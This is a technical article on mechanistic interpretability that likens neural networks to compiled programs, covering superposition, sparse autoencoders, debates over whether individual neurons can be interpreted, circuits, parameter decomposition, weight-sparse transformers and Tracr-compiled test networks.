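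Programmers also store several things in one place, but without losing any information. A byte can hold eight yes/no settings, one per bit. To test the third, a program combines the byte with the number 4 (00000100 in binary) using an AND instruction, which clears the other seven bits. The result is exact for all 256 combinations of settings, and an analyst can see from the 4 which bit is being tested. Unlike a byte, which can't hold a ninth setting, superposition makes room for an extra feature, but it causes errors when features coincide, and no instruction marks where each feature is.

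Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. The network might have no more features than neurons, with the features perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes. For example, if two such features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, and a rotation would separate the features without loss. The network might also represent features nonlinearly, or build its representations by composition without having separate features.

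### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, its neurons are the wrong units and researchers have to find the feature directions some other way. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. Its first half turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on. Its second half tries to rebuild the vector by adding up one learned direction for each number, scaled by that number. In the basic version, training minimises

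rebuilding error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the numbers cannot be negative and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero on any given input. Researchers then look at which inputs make each remaining number large and give it a label, much as an analyst renames iVar1.

A set of variables can have a small penalty and still be wrong. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "animal" and "dog", and every mention of a dog activates both. An autoencoder with both directions needs the numbers 1 and 1 to rebuild the vector, which total 2. An autoencoder with a single direction halfway between them needs only 1.41, so training favours the merged direction. The entry labelled "animal" then stays at zero whenever the animal is a dog, and someone looking only at the inputs that activate it might never notice.

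Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in tests. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well methods detect a chosen concept in a language model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. *Methodological disaster zone*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines, and reports the complaint that training them is more art than science. The baselines had an advantage on AxBench because they start from examples or a description of the concept, while a sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels. Still, if the autoencoders had recovered the model's actual variables, one would expect the right one to work at least as well as a simple baseline.

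### Slots and pointers

A sparse autoencoder treats an activation vector as an unordered collection of features. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that most programs use much more elaborate data structures, and assembly code is hard to read partly because it treats memory as a plain set of bytes. If a network represented a duck sitting on a capybara by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the sum would be the same as for a capybara sitting on a duck.

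A network could keep the order by transforming each item before adding it, so that the scene becomes Ax + By, where x represents the animal on top, y represents the one underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices that act as slots. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, the directions for "duck on top" and "duck underneath" are nearly perpendicular, and a later layer can read either slot. Attention heads do something similar, because each applies its own matrix to the information it moves.

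A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find two directions for every animal and list them as separate features. These duplicates, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features, could mislead someone trying to control a model. Suppose one direction records that the current word is toxic and its echo records that the previous word was. A detector trained at the end of a prompt might rely entirely on the echo and predict toxic output well. But removing the echo might do little if the network mostly uses the other direction to choose its next word.

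Some values may have no meaning of their own. In software, a pointer is a number that gives the address of something else, and an analyst follows it to understand it. Networks may use something similar, which Wattenberg and Viégas, citing earlier work, call ID vectors. Given "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Tokyo", a network could add one arbitrary tag to its vectors for Alice and Paris, and another to those for Bob and Tokyo. To answer where Bob lives, it would look for the city with Bob's tag.

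No label based on the text would fit such a tag, because the same tag might connect a dog to its owner in the next prompt. Software analysts recognise a pointer when an instruction uses it as an address. The closest clue in a network would be an attention head that matches tags, which a researcher would have to study pairs of positions to find. Researchers who look only for directions with an obvious meaning could miss these relations, a possibility Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter". They also describe echoes as a possibility, and leave open how often either occurs in real networks.

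In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested whether a direction keeps one meaning. A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one that steers towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if every direction stands for one concept and a vector's length shows how strongly that concept is present.

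A program can have a variable like this, such as a command code in which 1 means "print" and 2 means "save". A reader who took the number for a quantity would misunderstand it. But Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones with the desired effects, and a model might never produce them in normal use, so the result is stronger evidence about the risks of intervening on activations than about how networks ordinarily store information.

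### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire challenged the need to untangle networks, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable units. Cammarata had worked with Olah on some of that evidence.

A circuit in InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, says Cammarata now explains the cat and car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both. Almost any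 two things have something in common, so this explanation is convincing only if the neuron also responds to the V shape in other objects.

Retraining the network provides stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, a change that added no neurons should not have separated them. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

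Neurons in language models had looked even harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1. In 2023, one study of a small model gave its median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata later studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In the preliminary figures, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

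Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. Some neurons appeared to have extra jobs only because of a fault in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool didn't reveal this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

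Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that branch off from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader would still have to list several meanings to describe that neuron. But if the meanings are related, knowing one helps in finding the next, which wouldn't be true if they were packed together arbitrarily.

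*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Unlike the ReLU neurons described earlier, its neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, because each one takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies one by a gate computed from the other.

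Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step. The model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare, strong activations. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later components use its output. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, although they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

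They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

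Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

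That fits Olah's remark that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it. A program can also set one variable from many unrelated places. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

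### Replies to Goodfire

*Media Monitor* reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

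Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main role someone can name. An analyst who had named nearly every variable in an operating system would still have to work out what the code does with them.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct test of Goodfire's measurements and covers 23 open models. It measures how many neurons each model needs per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of dense models (those that use every neuron for every token), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in Granite, over narrower ranges of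 model size.

A programmer who pauses a function in a debugger may have a dozen variables to look at, while the network has 286,000 neurons. Even someone with perfect labels for all of them would need a way to group them before they could explain how the network predicted a single word.

The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when one counts all its neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

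Some of the apparent tidiness may come from the router, the component that sends each token to its experts. A neuron that receives only tokens about law will seem to represent a legal topic. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed. None of these measurements tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to study next.

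The text used for testing also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A role that a neuron plays on one prompt in a million would hardly affect an average over ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues found a mild example, a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A software analyst can sometimes find a rarely used variable by reading code that never runs in testing, but a description based on a neuron's activations will miss a rare role unless someone has tried an input that triggers it.

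In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects that, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity, information is compressed in the residual stream that carries it between neurons, but not in the neurons themselves. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-3, about 4.7 million neurons share a stream with only 12,288 entries per token. On this view, a researcher could treat neurons as variables but would have to trace the connections between them through overlapping directions, where some apparent connections would be only interference.

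## Functions and control flow inside a network

An analyst who knows what each variable holds still needs to know the program's functions and control flow to understand what the program does with those variables. Control flow is the order in which instructions run.

A function is a stretch of code that other code can run by jumping to its start. To use the invoice function, a program puts the array's address in rdi and its length in esi, then executes a `call` instruction, which saves the address of the next instruction and jumps to line 1. At `ret`, the processor jumps back to the saved address, and the caller finds the total in eax. The rules about where inputs and results go are called a calling convention. They let many parts of a program share one copy of a function, and they help a decompiler find it, because most calls contain the address where the function begins.

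A branch is a jump that depends on a condition, like the one on line 4. A loop contains a jump backwards, like the one on line 7, so the same instructions run as many times as the data require.

### A forward pass has no jumps

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a standard transformer, each token's vector goes through every layer once, in a fixed order. GPT-3 runs the same 96 layers whether it is adding 2 and 2 or continuing a legal contract.

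The input affects how information moves through the network. An attention head reads from different positions depending on the tokens, which is more like reading memory at a calculated address than like branching. A gated neuron multiplies its value by a gate value, so a gate near zero suppresses the neuron's effect. This resembles an `if` statement, but the network does the same arithmetic whatever the gate's value.

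Compilers also sometimes implement a condition without a jump. To compute the maximum of two numbers, many use a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. A decompiler can turn that instruction back into an `if` because it has only one meaning. But a multiplication in a network might implement a condition or just multiply two values, and a gate can be partly open.

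Mixture-of-experts models come closer to real branching, because the router leaves most experts unused for each token. But the router usually picks several experts and blends their outputs, and every token then continues to the same next layer. A person also can't read a condition such as "if the token is a number" directly from the router's scores.

Loops are harder to reproduce. Compilers sometimes "unroll" a short loop by writing out its body several times. A network that needs to repeat a step within one pass must likewise have a copy of that step in several layers, or else use a method that doesn't repeat anything. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found such a non-repeating method in a small transformer that OpenAI trained on Python code. The model had to close a list with `]` or, if the list was nested inside another, with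 `]]`.

A programmer would track nesting depth with a counter, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing bracket. In the transformer, one attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head applies a threshold to this average, attending to a default target when the average is too low and adding the signal for `]]` only when it is high enough.

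However, the circuit averages the signal over tokens instead of counting brackets, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer list. If the signal is 1 on opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02, which is less than a single bracket gives in a flat list of five tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability too. The name "count nesting depth" would describe this circuit's purpose but not its algorithm.

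A transformer is part of a true loop only when it generates text. Ordinary software appends each token the model outputs to the prompt and runs the forward pass again, so the backward jump is in that software, not in the weights. The text so far carries results from one pass to the next, which lets each pass do one step of a long calculation.

### Circuits and induction heads

Interpretability researchers look for circuits rather than functions. They describe a network as a graph of components, such as neurons or attention heads, connected by weights. To find a circuit, they choose a behaviour and replace components' activations with something uninformative, often their average over many texts. The circuit consists of the components they can't replace without disrupting the behaviour.

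Finding a circuit is more like taking a program slice than finding a function. A slice is all the code that affects a chosen value, wherever it is in the program. Its boundary depends on which value is chosen, whereas a function's boundary is set by the programmer. Two circuits can share most of their components, and we can infer little about what else a component does from its role in one of them.

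The best candidate for a reusable subroutine is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in transformers with only two attention layers. It continues a repeated sequence. If the input is `7 K 2 7`, K is a sensible guess for the next token because it followed the earlier 7.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
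2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query (a vector to compare with other positions) from its own token, 7. The other positions offer keys, which the head forms from the copies made in step 1.
3. The query matches position 2, whose copied token is 7, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The head copies position 2's own token, K, to position 4 and raises the score for K as the next token.

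| Position | Token | Copied previous token | Matches the query "7"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | no |
| 2 | K | 7 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | K | no |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | no |

The head compares the query with the copied tokens, so position 1 does not match even though its token is 7. Without step 1, the head would find the earlier 7 but not the token after it.

The mechanism resembles a function in that it takes the current token as its argument and returns the token that followed it the last time it appeared. It can work for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training. The network also reuses the mechanism, since the same weights run at every position in the text.

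An induction head runs on every token, whether or not the text repeats, so nothing calls it as a program calls a function. It adds its result to the residual stream without a return address to show which later layers use it. A later layer can't send it a new argument, because the forward pass has already moved past the head's layer. To do the same lookup on a value computed later, the network needs another copy of the lookup further on.

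A circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, shows both sharing and duplication of mechanisms. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". To do this, it has to detect that John appears twice and suppress that name. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, traced the connections between parts of the weights in this circuit. One part that detects duplicate names and another that performs induction both feed the head that suppresses the repeated name. The head therefore uses an induction mechanism for something other than continuing a sequence, much as different parts of a program can use the same subroutine. But the two mechanisms give the head much the same information, and a programmer would probably have written only one.

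### Rewriting the curve detectors by hand

If researchers have understood a piece of a network, they should be able to rebuild it from their description. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits* with the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, explains that these neurons made a good test case because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and because artificial curves are easy to draw for experiments.

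Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of ten neurons that detect curves by combining the lines and edges detected in earlier layers. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained values. When the researchers showed his network and the trained network synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handwritten neurons responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

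Software companies call this a clean-room reimplementation, in which programmers write new code from a description of what the old code does. It is much looser than perfect decompilation, because neither the weights nor the outputs have to match exactly. But it is stricter than judging whether an explanation sounds right, because a description that omits an important step would not produce a working detector.

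The handwritten curve detectors were not robust to colours and textures, so the description left out something that the trained neurons do. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, which researchers had missed by examining one neuron at a time. Curves are also an easy case, because their detectors form close to the input and anyone can draw a curve with a chosen radius. It is harder to generate test inputs for a neuron that responds to legal topics.

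### Splitting the weights into parts

The work on curves and induction started from neurons and heads, the units that the architecture provides. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these are poor units for dividing up a network, because one head can do several unrelated jobs and one job can involve several heads. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units by dividing up the weights themselves.

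*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, each of which is a full set of weights, mostly close to zero. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, if a part stored the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change the network's output only on questions about the sky.

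A small example shows how the second requirement determines which split is selected. The weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) doubles its first input and triples its second. One can split it into a part that doubles the first input and a part that triples the second, or into a part with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) and a part with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both pairs add up to the original matrix. But when only the first input is present, the first split needs one part and the second needs both, so the method selects the first.

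APD estimates which parts matter for an input from gradients (how much the output would change if each part changed slightly) and keeps a preset number of them. It is expensive, because every part is as large as the whole network, and the preset number has to be nearly right. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into very simple pieces:

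W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while a piece with g = 0 might shrink by any amount. Apart from a term that repeats the output test one layer at a time, training minimises

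(gap between W and the sum of the pieces)² + β × (change in output after the random shrinking) + γ × (sum of gᵖ over all pieces)

where β, γ and p are settings. The last term pushes every g towards zero, and the middle term pushes it back up for pieces that the network needs.

The random numbers help catch pieces that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" pieces together would wrongly confirm that these two are unimportant. Shrinking each by a different amount changes the output.

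Both methods have recovered mechanisms in toy networks where researchers knew roughly what to expect. In a network storing five features in two dimensions, SPD used five of its 20 available pieces, one for each feature. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. A harder test was a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function.

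The two methods disagreed about the weights leading out of those neurons. APD found 100 separate parts there, while SPD found a single block that the network uses for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer to expect, but they now think SPD is right and that APD's preset number was badly chosen. If the boundaries between functions can move with a setting in a network this small, the tidiness of a language model's decomposition is not enough evidence that the decomposition is correct.

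*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, also searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces, and trains the decomposition to limit that damage. It split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one token. Making more pieces available did not increase the number in use, which suggests the count reflects something about the model.

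Some of these pieces span several attention heads. One pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens, and removing one member of the pair sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it. So the first step of the induction example need not belong to a single head. Other pieces overlap in what they respond to. One key piece responds to "it", and another responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both pair with the same query piece, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", so the model has two partly redundant detectors for phrases like "it is".

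Experiments with VPD also show that a small circuit can be enough to produce a model's answer without including everything the model uses to produce it. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Using an ordinary pruning method, Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that could raise it to 0.895 on their own. The six formed a neat explanation, in which one path carried the information that a princess is female and the other responded to the verb. But when they searched for the worst combination of other pieces to leave switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they pruned again and trained the circuit to withstand that kind of search, it kept 150 pieces, and the search lowered the probability only to 0.443. They did not try to explain all 150.

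The decomposition itself has similar weaknesses. A longer search finds damaging combinations that drastically change the model's output even though every piece marked important is still in place. When the model runs on only the pieces marked important, it predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly 8–12% of its training.

Software analysts often test their understanding of a binary by patching it. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly changed the output direction of one piece of a model so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, like `:o`. The edit worked without retraining, but they had picked an easy target, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

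The largest model reached so far is Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion parameters), but Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its weight matrices in their main tests. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and checks the output of that matrix instead of the whole model's output. On a 2-billion-parameter model, a judge could pick out an unrelated example mixed in with a piece's typical inputs 62% of the time, compared with 20% for VPD, which is no better than chance. But their method scales further partly because it drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, the safeguard that exposed the six-piece explanation.

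### Training a network to have separable parts

Researchers can train a network to be easier to divide into parts, rather than dividing one that is already trained. Gao and colleagues did this with their Python models by setting most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in every matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

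They then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text equally well. The one that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find where the string began and copies the second to the current position.

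This is about as close to a readable function as anyone has found in a trained transformer, but it is not isolated as a function would be. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. The bracket-counting circuit is far less isolated, with 283 connections for six components. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing which task to look at.

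Programmers also give up speed for readability when they compile a "debug" version of a program, which keeps names and leaves out optimisations that scramble the code. But a debug version is still the same program, while a weight-sparse transformer is a different network from the one people want to understand. It needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

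Researchers also dispute whether the small circuits are the real ones. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the reduction in size but argues that pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't contain, noting that similar methods can extract good performance on image tasks from networks with random weights. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit's nodes badly harms performance, which shows that the model uses those nodes, but not that it uses them the way the pruned circuit does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on finding a small circuit. It reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights make sense individually, far more than in dense models.

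Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one to learn about the dense model, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

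## Writing a program and compiling it into transformer weights

Compiling a program into weights produces a network whose algorithm researchers already know, so they can check whether their interpretability methods find the right answer.

### RASP

Such a compiler needs a language that can express only what a transformer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced one, called RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input token. Programs start from two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and build new ones with three kinds of operation:

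- An element-wise operation does the same calculation at every position, as an MLP layer does. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition. This corresponds to the pattern of positions an attention head attends to.
- `aggregate` averages a sequence over the selected positions, which corresponds to the information the head then moves.

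This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it, and the third averages the marks over those positions. On the input "x a c x" it gives:

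| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

RASP excludes operations that a transformer can't perform. A program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, and `select` must evaluate each pair of positions independently. These restrictions let a programmer tell from the code how large a transformer the task needs, because each `aggregate` uses one attention head, in a later layer than the ones that compute its inputs.

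Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, but didn't compile programs into weights. On seven of the tasks, the best network got more than 99.5% of test cases right. Some networks had attention patterns that resembled those of the RASP program. In a network trained to reverse a sequence, a second-layer head matched the program's almost exactly, but the first layer seemed to compute the sequence's length differently.

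The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but trained networks with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. They had apparently learned to count how often each letter occurred, which is enough to sort a sequence when the alphabet is small. So a RASP program shows one way a transformer could do a task, which may not be the way a trained transformer does it.

### Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, built the missing compiler and described it in *Tracr*. Tracr first translates RASP into an intermediate language called Craft, in which every direction in the residual stream has a label, much as an ordinary compiler might go through assembly code. It takes six steps, shown here for the program above:

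1. Tracr draws a graph of which values depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It works out which values each variable could take. This is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With at most four tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be one of seven fractions.
3. It translates each operation separately. The element-wise step `is_x` becomes a small MLP, and the `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head.
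4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that part for the whole run.
6. It merges pieces that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting network has a residual stream of 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token, its position, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing because the program doesn't use it. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP layer does nothing. Printing the residual stream after each layer shows the columns of the table above filling in.

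In RASP a position is either selected or not, but an attention head turns scores into proportions, and even a very low score gets some share. Tracr therefore uses extreme scores. By default a selected position scores 100 and an unselected one 0, which makes the unselected position's share smaller by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>. The proportions also have to sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has selected nothing. To handle this, Tracr puts a start marker before the input and can give it a score of 50, so that the head attends to the marker only when no other position is selected.

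The start marker also makes counting possible. RASP's `selector_width` operation counts how many positions each position selects. To compute it, a head attends equally to the selected positions and the marker, reading a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. The average is 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, so selecting three positions gives 1/4. The next MLP layer converts this average to w. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse transformer also took an average, but it had no such correction, so it failed on long lists.

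Compiling loses information here too. When an element-wise step has categorical inputs and outputs, Tracr implements it as an MLP that works as a lookup table, so the weights store the output for each input but not the formula. For example, taking the absolute value of a count produces the same table as replacing negative numbers with zero, because a count is never negative, so no decompiler could recover from the weights which formula the programmer wrote.

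### Compressing a compiled network

A compiled network that reserves a separate place for every variable is easy to read but wastes space. To see what would happen if the variables had to share it, Lindner and colleagues added one matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer entries whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads it. They trained only this matrix, by gradient descent, to keep the final answer and each layer's output close to those of the original network.

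The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with six entries as with 14. With eight, the three variables that matter most (whether the token is "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly did not share entries with other variables. The network dropped the indicators for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. It stored the position indicators in superposition, meaning that their directions overlapped. This fits the usual account of when superposition does little harm, because a token has only one position, so two of these indicators are never on together. `is_x` and the indicator for the token "x" also overlapped, presumably because they carry almost the same information.

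A second program, which sorts numbers, gave a less tidy result. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The compiled network had used a separate entry for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one used a single entry whose size gave the place. The labels that came with the compiled network were therefore no longer right, even though the researchers had trained only one matrix and had penalised departures from the original. If such limited training can change how a network stores a variable, ordinary training could do so much more freely.

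### Test cases with known answers

Researchers have mostly used compiled networks to test interpretability tools. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects the 121 RASP programs mentioned earlier. GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand.

*TracrBench* recommends these networks for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on Tracr's much simpler ones, while success on Tracr's networks is weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones. A method might read off single entries of the residual stream, for example, which works only because Tracr gives each variable its own entry. Lindner and colleagues also call such tests a minimum bar, but they add that a method could fail on a compiled network because it relies on something only trained networks have, so a failure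 does not necessarily rule the method out.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test cases more realistic. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 transformers, 85 of which use algorithms from Tracr programs. The networks are trained, but in a way that forces them to follow the program.

It does this by swapping values between inputs. Suppose the program computes `frac_prevs` on "x a c x", but someone replaces `is_x` with its values for "a a c x", which are 0, 0, 0, 1. The program now returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The researchers choose a component of the new network to represent `is_x`, make the same swap there, and train the network to return the same altered output. An earlier version of the method did only this, and unassigned components often ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values in those components, and penalise the network if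 its output changes.

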